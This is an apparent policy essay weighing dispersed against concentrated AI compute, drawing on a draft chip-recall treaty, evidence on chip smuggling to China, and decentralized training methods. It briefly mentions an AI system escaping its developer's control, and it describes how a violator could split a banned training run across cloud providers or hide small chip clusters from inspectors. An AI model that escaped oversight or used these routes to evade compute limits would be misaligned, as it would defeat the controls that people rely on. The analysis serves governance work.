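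Pindyck calls unrecoverable costs "sunk costs" and the permanent damage that early action prevents a "sunk benefit". In his example, each ton of a pollutant in the environment does $20 of damage a year. Factories emit 300,000 tons a year, and permanently ending those emissions would cost $2 billion, none of it recoverable. About 2% of the accumulated pollution disappears each year, and the discount rate is 4%. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports the policy once the annual damage reaches $16 a ton, so it supports going ahead at $20.

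But future damage is uncertain and might fall. When Pindyck includes that uncertainty, he finds that the government should wait until the damage reaches $32 a ton. Acting at $20 would produce a net benefit of about $0.5 billion on average, but the option to act later is worth $0.78 billion. If the damage is twice as volatile, the threshold rises to about $60.

Permanent pollution, by contrast, is a reason to act sooner. If the pollutant never disappeared, Pindyck's formula would put the threshold at about $21 instead of $32, because each ton avoided would prevent damage forever. So the right time to act depends not only on how lasting the damage is, but also on how much of the policy's cost can't be recovered and how uncertain both are.

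Dispersed chips resemble the pollution because each year's sales to small buyers add to a stock that governments can't easily withdraw, although chips eventually wear out. Concentration resembles the equipment because a government that chooses it may be unable to get back what it gave up. It is a mistake to consider only the permanence of dispersal or only the entrenchment that concentration can cause.

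In Pindyck's example, a government orders power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from smoke. If the scrubbers turn out to be unnecessary, the only loss is their price, which the government knew when it adopted the policy. Concentrating compute is different because its owners can use it to resist later reforms, so concentration can keep getting harder to reverse after the original decision. The government may not discover how hard until it tries to change course.

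### An illustration with numbers

A calculation can compare the two mistakes. Let p be the chance that governments will need a pause, r the chance that a recall of dispersed chips would then work, and L the harm if the recall failed. The expected loss from dispersing chips is p(1 − r)L.

Let q be the chance that the holders of concentrated compute will abuse their control, s the chance that opening up compute would then work, and M the harm if it failed. The expected loss from concentration is q(1 − s)M.

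The numbers here are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a need for a pause and an abuse of control each have a 20% chance of arising, and failing to meet the need or stop the abuse would do 100 units of harm. If a recall has a 20% chance of working, dispersing chips has an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.8 × 100, or 16. If opening up has an 80% chance of working, concentrating them has an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.2 × 100, or 4, so concentration is better. But if opening up has only a 20% chance of working, concentration also has an expected loss of 16, and the two options are equally bad.

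The comparison also depends on how bad the harms are. The table shows the expected loss from concentration for different values of s and M. The expected loss from dispersal is 16 in every case.

| Chance that opening up works (s) | Loss from concentration if M = 100 | Loss from concentration if M = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 64 |

If someone thinks the abuse of concentrated compute would be four times as bad as a failed pause, they would be indifferent between the two policies even if opening up had an 80% chance of working. Someone who gives more weight to a failed pause, perhaps because they think it would lead to human extinction, could favor concentration even if it were almost impossible to undo.

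### The chance of opening up when it matters

The most misleading number in this calculation is probably s, the chance that opening up compute would work in a world where its holders are already abusing their control. The holders in such a world are likely to be unusually powerful, so an estimate of s based on today's governments, laws and companies could be too high.

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* makes a similar point about human extinction. Some people argue that humanity should avoid extinction even if we don't know whether its future will be good, because our descendants can always decide to end civilization. But according to the essay, people in the worst futures would probably lack the power or the motivation to do so. If they could coordinate that well, their world probably wouldn't have become so terrible. One reader comments that the option value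 argument works best when the person making it will also make the later choice.

That comment also applies to compute. The people who would most want to widen access to it, such as researchers without chips or citizens under surveillance, wouldn't make that decision. A government that says concentration preserves "our" options may mean the government's own options.

A second invented example shows how much this can change the result. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of advancing slowly and a 20% chance of advancing rapidly. Rapid progress gives the holders of compute much greater advantages, so they are more likely to abuse their control and harder to stop when they do.

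| AI progress | Probability | Chance of abuse | Chance that opening up works | Contribution to expected loss (M = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Rapid | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 12.8 |

Across all futures, the chance of abuse is still 20%, and the chance that opening up would work is still 80%. If we put those averages into the formula, we again get an expected loss of 4. The actual expected loss is 13, because most of the abuse happens in futures where opening up usually fails. Among the futures with abuse, opening up works only 35% of the time.

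Rapid progress could also make a pause more urgent. A system alarming enough to make a government want a pause might also give its owner the cyberattack tools, money or political influence to refuse one. Concentrated chips would then be hard to shut down even though they were easy to find. Even if the owner cooperated, the government might be reluctant to spread compute to more owners while enforcing a pause, because it would have more places to monitor. The emergency could therefore leave the existing owners with more control just when others had the most reason to want it taken away.

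This connection isn't certain. A frightening advance might turn voters and politicians against the holders, or give the government better tools than the companies have. An AI disaster could also make a recall more likely to succeed, because the government may search for hidden chips with an urgency that nobody would support today. But the advance that caused the disaster might have made small numbers of chips more dangerous, so the government would have to find nearly all of them. Both r and s are therefore chances of success in a crisis, and estimates based on normal conditions could be too high or too low.

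### What the calculation leaves out

The formulas leave out the harm and expense of a successful reversal. A recall might work only after police had searched thousands of private buildings, and a company's break-up might interrupt services that millions of people used. The formulas also leave out reversals that partly work or come late. A fuller calculation would include the harm and expense of success and replace the single chance of failure with a range of outcomes.

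They also assume that each policy carries only one of the two dangers. But a pause could fail even with concentrated chips, if a company defied the government or rival countries couldn't agree. A 10% chance of failure whenever a pause was needed would add 0.2 × 0.1 × 100, or 2, to the expected loss from concentration. And dispersing chips wouldn't rule out an abuse of power, since one of the many owners might still gain a decisive lead.

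Governments can also choose partial dispersal, and the expected loss may not rise steadily as more chips spread. The first few thousand chips in small university clusters might add almost no danger, while a later shipment that let someone assemble a large hidden cluster might add a great deal. An average loss for "dispersal" would hide that difference.

The largest omission is probably what people gain while they wait, which Fisher's decision rule counts as first-period benefits. Wider ownership of chips might bring more competition, more independent research and less dependence on a few companies. Concentration might bring cheaper computing and better security. Only the benefits that renting chips can't provide count in favor of dispersal. If the expected loss is 16 from dispersal and 4 from concentration, dispersal would need to bring at least 12 more units of benefit than concentration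 to be the better choice. If the loss from concentration is 13, it would need to bring only 3 more.

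## Finding and gathering dispersed chips

The last section's example assumed, for illustration, a 20% chance that a recall of dispersed chips would work. To help estimate the real chance, we can use a detailed plan researchers have written for gathering up the world's AI chips, and evidence from years of American export controls about what happens when chips end up where a government doesn't want them.

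The plan is part of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposed treaty that Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted in 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those of more than 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as many operations as the ban would allow.

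### What chip owners would have to do

The draft's rules for chip owners cover any set of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one set if they are in one place, are joined by fast links, or work together on a task. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so very few individuals would own a covered set. But many universities and small companies could afford three standard eight-chip servers, which would be covered if kept in one building.

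Each country would have 120 days to find every covered cluster on its territory, list the chips, and bring them into facilities declared to the coalition. It would submit a register of the chips' locations and any available serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move AI chips would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction, so that an owner couldn't report chips as broken and then secretly repair them.

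Under consolidation, most chips would stay where they are. A data center with more than 10,000 H100e could become a monitored facility if inspectors could secure it, and its owner could keep running existing AI models there. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100e would have to move, but their owners would keep legal title and use the chips over the network, as cloud customers already do.

Governments could buy the chips or offer owners incentives, such as subsidized electricity, to house them in a monitored facility. The US government could also use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use in return for fair payment. Money is probably not the main obstacle. At the 2025 price, buying the chips in a thousand clusters of 100 H100s each would cost about $3 billion, less than a third of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026.

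Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data center, and any plant they couldn't monitor would have to stop making them. Scher and colleagues expect this to be fairly easy because few companies make the most advanced chips and the memory they use. But they argue that governments would have to track old chips too, because the danger depends on how many chips are missing, even if those become a small share of the world's stock.

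### Why the line is at 16 chips

The 16-chip limit comes from a calculation of how long a banned training run would take. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic and run at half their top speed, which gives about 10¹⁵ operations a second for one H100 and 1.6 × 10¹⁶ for 16. At that rate, a run of 10²² operations takes about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, and a run of 10²⁴ takes two years.

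Someone with 16 undeclared H100s could therefore do a week of training that should have had approval, but a banned run would take much longer. With more chips, the time falls in proportion. The table combines these times with the draft's assessments of how hard clusters of each size would be to find and the target dates in its Appendix D, which explains how the search would work.

| Cluster size (H100e) | Difficulty of finding it | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Target date for registering it |
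|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | Perhaps quite difficult below this size | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | Probably challenging | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | Not covered | 32 years | Never |

Small clusters are harder to find because the methods that detect large sites from a distance stop working. A site with more than 10,000 H100e usually fills a large building, has its own electrical substation, and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Owners could try to disguise one as another business that uses a lot of power, so the draft suggests inspecting aluminum smelters to make sure they haven't been turned into data centers. But a hundred H100s, at about 700 watts each, use roughly as much electricity as a hundred average American homes, and Appendix D doesn't count satellites or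 power records as useful for finding a cluster that small.

Below about 1,000 H100e, a search depends much more on people and paperwork. Owners would have to report their clusters, and officials would check the reports against the sales records of chip designers, server manufacturers and distributors. They could also interview the technicians who build and maintain data centers, reward people who hand in chips, protect whistleblowers, and have police pose as chip dealers. All of these methods can fail. For example, a seller's records may end with the first buyer, and a whistleblower can only report a cluster they know about.

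A government's rivals would have a harder time finding chips in its territory than the government itself would. Chinese police could run a sting operation in Shenzhen, but American agents could not do so without violating Chinese sovereignty. Foreign inspectors might see only samples of sales records. These limits add to the difficulty Barnett described in convincing rivals that no chips are hidden, and suspicion alone might break the treaty.

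Scher and colleagues base their difficulty ratings on judgment, not on a trial search. A government could run such a trial by asking one agency to set up several small clusters without telling another, then seeing how many the second agency found in 120 days.

### How quickly the search would have to work

The draft's two timetables are not quite consistent. The treaty text allows 120 days for every covered cluster, but Appendix D allows two years for clusters between 16 and 100 H100e. A country that followed the appendix could be in breach of the treaty for 20 months. Scher and colleagues discuss a staged deadline as an alternative but warn that it would give states more opportunity to hide chips and set up secret data centers.

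The dates in the appendix closely match the time clusters need to complete a banned run, but each date covers a range of sizes, so some clusters could finish long before they are registered. A cluster of 1,000 H100e would take 12 days, and officials are supposed to have found all larger ones by Day 10. A cluster of 900 H100e could finish in 13 days, but officials would have until Day 100 to register it. One with 90 H100e would take a little over four months and might stay unregistered for two years.

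That would be a violation, but perhaps not a disaster. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ operations because they don't expect models trained with that much compute using 2025 methods to be dangerous. By Barnett's figures, training a frontier model takes at least ten times as many chips as the 900-chip cluster has. Better training methods, or better ways to train one model across many sites, would shrink this margin.

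The search would also have to start well before Day 1. The draft assumes that national authorities will already be monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100e when the treaty takes effect, and will have trained staff and prepared buildings to receive relocated chips. A government that started only in an emergency would take longer. It might locate the large data centers in days or weeks, but it might then have to build extra capacity before it could move the smaller clusters in.

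Scher and colleagues expect officials to register most chips quickly because a few large sites hold most of the compute, though most clusters would take longer. They base this on a curve fitted to data about known AI supercomputers. That data is weak evidence about clusters that somebody has deliberately hidden, so the true number of small clusters could be quite different.

Recall can therefore partly succeed, but the percentage of chips recovered is a poor measure of success because the size of the remaining clusters also matters. If officials recovered 90% of the roughly 5 million H100e held outside the five hyperscalers, 500,000 would still be missing. If those were split into 5,000 separate clusters of 100, each owner would need four months to reach the treaty's limit and would have far too little compute to train a frontier model. An owner of one of five clusters of 100,000 could reach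 the limit in an afternoon. Large clusters would be much easier to find, however, so the chips still missing after a serious search would probably be in small ones. The claim that nobody could gather dispersed chips is therefore too strong for large clusters in countries that cooperate, but it may well be right for small clusters.

### Counting the chips that went missing

American export controls provide the best evidence about chips that a government has lost track of. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Smugglers responded by setting up front companies and sending chips through other countries.

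Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is roughly a third of China's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) explains the method.

The estimate combines two methods. The first starts with chips leaving legal channels. Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and news reports, covering about 282,000 H100e. It reduced this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. The resulting median was about 530,000 H100e.

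The adjustment for unnoticed smuggling is the largest source of uncertainty. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters detect between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, with a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. That range implies between 0.25 and nine unnoticed chips for every detected one.

The second method starts with the market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the probable number of sellers by the number of chips each might handle in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. This gave a median estimate of about 700,000 chips. The two methods should produce similar estimates because smugglers must both divert a chip from legal channels and get it to a buyer, and the results do roughly agree.

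Other estimates are also close, but they aren't independent. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk used that estimate to reach a total of 452,000 H100e through 2025, and Epoch AI's market model is also partly based on it. If the Center's assumptions about sellers were wrong, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

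Two cases account for almost 90% of the known total. Prosecutors say employees of Supermicro, an American server manufacturer, sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed many of them on to China. In the other case, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may be in China, or there may be an innocent explanation.

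The Megaspeed count compared a seller's records with the chips on the premises, as the draft treaty would require on a larger scale. It showed that chips were missing but not where they had gone. Similarly, the estimate of 660,000 gives a rough idea of how many chips officials would have to look for in a recall, but not where those chips are.

### How much has the US government seized?

On December 8, 2025, American officials announced the results of Operation Gatekeeper, a smuggling investigation. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, a Texas businessman and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. Prosecutors say people in the wider network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company and described the goods as generic computer parts.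 The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

Even if the whole $50 million had been H100s at their 2025 price, that would be about 1,600 chips, or 0.25% of Epoch AI's median estimate of all smuggled chips. The department also described the seized chips as "destined for" China and other restricted places, so it had stopped them on the way. By Epoch AI's count, 1,776 chips from the Texas businessman's company had already reached China.

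*Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a Florida case with the same pattern. Prosecutors said that a fake real estate company got 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips into China, and that law enforcement disrupted two later attempts. The government is asking a court to let it keep 50 H200s from one of those attempts. In another case, three people allegedly tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million, but a company's compliance checks stopped the purchase. They then tried to order 500 more and failed again.

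Large penalties don't necessarily mean that officials recovered many chips. Gerut reports that the Commerce Department's export-control agency announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for semiconductor technology sent illegally to China. Most of that came from two companies, one for shipping chipmaking equipment and the other for transferring chip design technology.

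These cases suggest that stopping a chip before it leaves is much easier than getting it back. They don't show that getting it back is impossible, because American police can't search buildings in China and nobody has organized a recall there.

### Smugglers and treaty partners

A treaty would change the legal position of anyone holding smuggled chips in China. Selling them there is legal today, though exporting them from the United States is not, so dealers have little reason to hide from the Chinese authorities. In 2024, American reporters found dozens of dealers, many of them through online marketplaces. If the Chinese government wanted the chips, it could begin by questioning these dealers and demanding their customer lists.

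The Chinese government would also have better records than outsiders do. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government documents and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips over about six months. The chips were part of much larger contracts with little-known suppliers. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the problem. If a foreign nonprofit could trace purchases this small, Chinese officials with access to complete contracts and bank records could presumably trace many more.

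Most export-control investigations take years, according to David Rybicki, a lawyer quoted by Gerut. The plan's deadline is only 120 days, but inspectors under the treaty would have less to do. They would only have to find the chips, while prosecutors have to prove who broke the law and what they knew. A government could also offer owners an amnesty and a good price.

Other differences would make a recall harder than fighting smuggling. Customs officers can concentrate on ports and large orders, whereas a recall has to reach chips already in use. Owners who are open about their chips today might hide them once their own government came to collect them. Governments might also keep some chips themselves. For example, the United States and China could both sign the treaty and search hard for privately owned chips, but leave a secret military cluster off the register.

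So the record on smuggling probably makes recall look harder than it would be in countries whose governments sincerely want it to work. It may be a reasonable guide for a country that refuses to sign. Outsiders could cut off that country's supply of new chips and perhaps locate its biggest sites, but they would need to change the government's mind or use force to collect the chips already there.

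### The H200 licenses

On the day the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China, The Wire China reported. The H200 was one of the two chips that the Texas network had been smuggling. A government can withdraw a license to sell chips, but doing so doesn't bring back the chips that have already arrived.

The US government began reviewing export applications individually in January 2026. Records released by a congressional committee show that between December 2025 and May 2026 it approved the shipment of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Of these, 150,000 were for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. But the records list the chips as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More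 Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that deliveries of H200s to China were still negligible. Beijing restricted imports because it wanted Chinese companies to rely less on American technology. When it let some H200s in that August, most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to enter the mainland.

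Later that month, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, without saying why or whether the halt was permanent. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion worth of them in the previous quarter, and that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. At the 2025 price of an H100, $2.4 billion would pay for fewer than 80,000 chips, so that quarter's sales can't explain most of the stock in Hong Kong. Even when sales are legal, outsiders struggle to tell how many chips have gone where.

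The US government could cancel a license for chips that Nvidia hasn't shipped, and it wouldn't have to locate any chips to do so. It can't use the same power to retrieve the H200s already in Chinese data centers. The chips in Hong Kong are also beyond direct US control, though Beijing can still keep them off the mainland. So far, China's import policy has limited the spread of these chips more than American licensing has, but China could reverse that policy at any time.

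The H200s that did arrive would be among the easier chips to recall under a treaty. Ten thousand of them in one place would form a cluster of a size that Scher and colleagues think is probably easy to find. American export records also identify the approved buyers, while smuggled chips have no such records. Legal sales can therefore put more chips out of Washington's reach, but those chips would be easier to find than smuggled ones if Beijing ever agreed to a recall.

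The US government has more options when Chinese companies rent chips in other countries. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that it described as bringing controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments (BIS 2026). Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to any data center that provides more than about 760 H100e of compute, by the draft treaty's conversion, to companies based in China. The rule also requires licenses for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because chips could be diverted from there.

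Data centers already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An operator could comply by closing a few accounts, without moving any chips. But the restrictions would affect only future supplies, so the threat would matter less to an operator that already had all the chips it needed.

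## How time changes the danger of dispersed chips

Chips break and go out of date, so if no more are dispersed, the number in unknown hands can only fall. A government that can't collect them might therefore hope to wait for the danger to pass. But AI developers keep finding ways to do more with the same hardware, so the remaining chips could become more dangerous even as their number falls.

### Old chips and new ones

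Waiting helps only if new chips don't replace the ones that fail. Barnett expects new production to be considerably easier for governments to track than chips already sold. According to Epoch AI, the main companies to watch besides TSMC are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which make the fast memory that AI chips need, and ASML in the Netherlands, the only supplier of the machines that etch the finest circuits. The main exception is Huawei, whose chips come from a separate Chinese supply chain and made up roughly 6% of the total in 2025. Supervising that chain would require Beijing's cooperation.

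Chips go out of date fairly quickly. Epoch AI measured how long developers kept using each chip design for frontier models, defined as the ten largest by training compute at the time. Among five recent designs that had dropped out of use, the median time from the chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years.

Those figures show when leading developers moved on to something better. An H100 that no frontier developer wants can still do as many operations a second as when it was new. It costs more to run than newer chips, though, because leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. A three-year-old cluster therefore draws about 2.7 times as much power as a new one with the same computing power, which also makes it a little easier to find. A hidden developer who couldn't get newer chips would probably accept the higher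 running costs and the added risk of being found.

Only physical failure removes chips from the stock, and its rate is much less certain. It depends on how hard owners run their chips, how well they cool them and whether they can get spare parts, which may be difficult for anyone in hiding. The example below assumes a loss of 10% a year.

Epoch AI found that total AI computing capacity worldwide had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. A fixed number of scattered chips therefore becomes a smaller share of the total even if none of them fails.

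Growth may be slowing. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power added each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. These figures measure additions rather than the total stock, but the stock can't grow at a faster rate than its additions for long.

### Why old chips become more useful

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. Barnett cites estimates of the yearly reduction that range from threefold to 60-fold. They differ so much partly because researchers measure different things.

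Epoch AI estimates that better training techniques and data cut the compute needed to develop an equally capable model threefold a year. The 60-fold figure, from Scher, measures "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute that a later developer needs to match what someone else has already achieved. Matching a result is easier than achieving it first because later developers know it is possible, can copy published methods, and can train their models on the answers of better ones.

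Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* gives an early example of smaller models catching up. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a reported 1.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Within 18 months, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks. We can't infer from this how much training compute the later developers saved, because developers often train small models on far more text, and a small model can match a large one on popular tests without matching it elsewhere.

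Even one developer's gains can look different depending on how they are measured. Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, changed its training recipe so that only part of the model processes each piece of text. According to *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026), this gave a 6.7-fold speedup in theory but 3.6-fold in practice on the project's Google chips. Owners of scattered chips may also gain less from new methods than theory predicts. The gain from a switch like Marin's also happens only once, so it can't be treated as a yearly rate.

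How long controls on compute could last depends heavily on the choice of estimate. Barnett thinks that controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Suppose training a frontier model today takes 10,000 chips, the bottom of his range. At threefold progress a year, one such chip could do the same job after just over eight years. At 60-fold progress, it would take a little over two. Neither figure is a forecast, and one chip might not have enough memory anyway.

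### A worked example

Suppose that governments have lost track of 660,000 H100e, the median estimate of what smugglers took into China, and that no more chips go missing. Each year, a tenth of the missing chips that still work fail. The world's stock starts at 20 million H100e and doubles every seven months, while algorithms become three times as efficient each year.

| Years passed | Untracked chips left (H100e) | World stock (H100e) | Untracked share | Number of chips needed at the start for the same results |
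|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 660,000 | 20 million | 3.3% | 660,000 |
| 1 | 594,000 | 66 million | 0.9% | 1.8 million |
| 2 | 535,000 | 215 million | 0.25% | 4.8 million |
| 3 | 481,000 | 707 million | 0.07% | 13 million |

After three years, the untracked chips are a negligible part of the world's stock, but they can do as much as about 13 million chips could at the start. That was nearly two-thirds of all AI compute at the time.

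Slower growth in the stock would make little difference. If the stock doubled every nine months, the untracked share would still fall to 0.15%. Faster chip failure would not solve the government's problem either. If 30% of the chips failed each year, only 226,000 would be left, but they could do the work of 6 million. Two-thirds of the chips would have to fail every year to cancel out threefold annual progress.

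If progress were 60-fold a year, after three years the same 481,000 chips would match about 100 billion chips at the start. The size of that figure is a reason to doubt that anyone could sustain such a rate for three years, or that it applies to every kind of capability.

The assumption that no more chips go missing matters more. If 3.3% of the growing stock remained untracked, governments would have lost track of about 23 million H100e by the end of the third year. They can wait for dispersed chips to disappear only if they have already stopped new ones from dispersing.

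### Share and capability

The danger to a pause depends mainly on what the untracked chips can do. Their share of the world's stock still matters somewhat, because governments could use a large supervised stock for defense. For example, they might run existing models to find and fix software flaws before the group with the untracked chips exploited them. That would help less against an engineered virus or an AI system that had escaped its developer's control.

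For a balance of power, an owner's share of the world's compute matters more than the absolute amount. The owners of 0.07% of it can't serve as many customers as a hyperscaler or run as many AI agents as a major government. So these chips become less useful as a counterweight to the largest owners, even as they threaten a pause more each year.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to disperse chips as protection against concentrated power, because the danger from a single round of dispersal grows over time while the counterweight it provides shrinks. Independent owners would need a steady supply of new chips to remain a counterweight, and those chips would add to the number that governments might have to recall. But some benefits would last longer. A university team that studies how models work can do more with its old chips as methods improve, even if its share of the world's compute falls.

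A pause would also change the rates in the example. Companies might buy fewer chips if they couldn't train better models on them. Followers would have no new leading models to copy, and governments could restrict research into more efficient training. With 10% of chips failing each year, the capability of the untracked stock would fall only if algorithmic progress slowed to less than about 11% a year.

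Barnett points out that relatively few people can meaningfully advance the frontier, so a government trying to evade limits on research would struggle to recruit them for a secret program without anyone noticing. But if AI systems could do the research themselves, restricting human researchers would be far less effective.

### Training one model on scattered chips

The example treats all the untracked chips as one machine. Their owners could get closer to that with distributed training, in which separate sites train a single model while exchanging little data. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes runs that one organization spreads over several sites from runs in which a community pools its chips with no central coordinator. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 the first way, using several data centers. Runs of this kind don't make a recall much harder while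 the sites are huge. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites, each of which would still use almost a gigawatt.

Slow internet connections make it harder to pool chips at different sites. In the usual method, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data. After every batch, the sites exchange their changes so that all the copies match again. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that, for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, each exchange would take about eight days over a typical home connection, and the whole training run would take about 5,000 years.

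Low-communication training methods let sites exchange data less often and in smaller amounts. With DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site can train alone for up to 500 steps between exchanges, with only a small loss in performance. Sites can also shrink each exchange by rounding off their changes to the model, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for later.

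Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, combined these techniques to train a model with 72 billion parameters. Sites exchanged changes every 30 steps instead of every step. From each block of 4,096 numbers, a site sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This took 896 bits per block instead of about 131,000, a 146-fold reduction. Together, the smaller and less frequent exchanges cut total traffic by a factor of about 4,400.

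The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in the ordinary way on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6% but did slightly better on several other tests. The result shows that the method works at this size, but LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so the result doesn't show that the method can produce a frontier model.

Another approach splits the model itself, so that each machine holds only some of its layers. This lets machines with too little memory for a full copy take part. Pluralis Research's *Agora* (2026) describes a run in which 330 contributors joined and left as they liked while their machines, most of them with consumer graphics chips, trained a model over 40 days.

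The table compares these runs with two others that used the internet. The compute figures follow the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text.

| Model | Parameters | Training operations | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s at 14 sites |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 3 × 10²³ | Approved participants only |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 5 × 10²³ | At least eight B200s per participant |
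| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 3 × 10²² | 330 machines, mostly consumer chips |

Training Covenant-72B used about half the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. But a B200 does more than twice as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100, so every participant had more than the 16 H100 equivalents that the treaty would allow without registration. Most of the machines used to train Pluralis-8B would probably have been exempt, but that run used only about a fortieth of the limit.

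### How far pooling can go

Training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. In DiLoCo experiments, moving from one site to eight had the same effect as dividing the compute by 1.5. Epoch AI extends that trend to estimate that training across 10,000 sites would take about six times as much compute as training in one data center for the same result. With that penalty, the 481,000 chips in the example could do the work that about 2 million chips could have done at the start, compared with 13 million without it. That is still three times what the original 660,000 could have done in a single data center.

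Broken chips are less of an obstacle. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) tested a method that lets groups of chips keep training when others fail. When failures were frequent, the system spent 88% of its time on useful training, compared with 58% for a conventional method, and the finished models performed equally well.

The harder problem is getting enough chips. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models. The compute used in these runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. Epoch AI still thought they were unlikely to catch up this decade. Kryś and colleagues also expect the hyperscalers to stay ahead, because low-communication methods don't reduce the compute a model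 needs, and large companies can use them too.

A pause could fail well before volunteers could rival the largest companies, since a treaty would set a fixed limit. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers for protein research, is one guide to how large a network could grow. Epoch AI calculates that a network with Folding@home's peak computing power could do about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, 20 times the draft treaty's limit.

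A violator might not need to pool chips. Marin is training a model with 535 billion parameters on 11 Nvidia systems of 72 chips each, according to Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026). Those 792 chips should complete about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations in three months. By the draft treaty's conversion, they are equivalent to roughly 2,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues are unsure how easily officials could find a cluster close to that size.

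Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting problems and receiving scores, is easier to spread over many sites because the sites need to communicate less. Each site can generate attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model and send back the results. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* reports that compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz thought fears about distributed training were overstated because only about a dozen companies owned enough compute for frontier models. But the article also warns that a shift toward reinforcement learning could make monitoring harder.

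### Detecting a divided training run

A developer could divide a banned run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a small, permitted job. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring". The cloud companies might notice if they compared which addresses their customers' machines contacted and how much data they sent. But the sites that trained INTELLECT-1 exchanged data only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could vary or lengthen the gaps to hide the pattern.

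The draft treaty's definition of a cluster would make a run split across sites illegal, but inspectors would still have to discover that the sites were working together. Networks that recruit strangers are hard to keep secret because investigators can join them. A single organization that controlled many small sites would be harder to expose.

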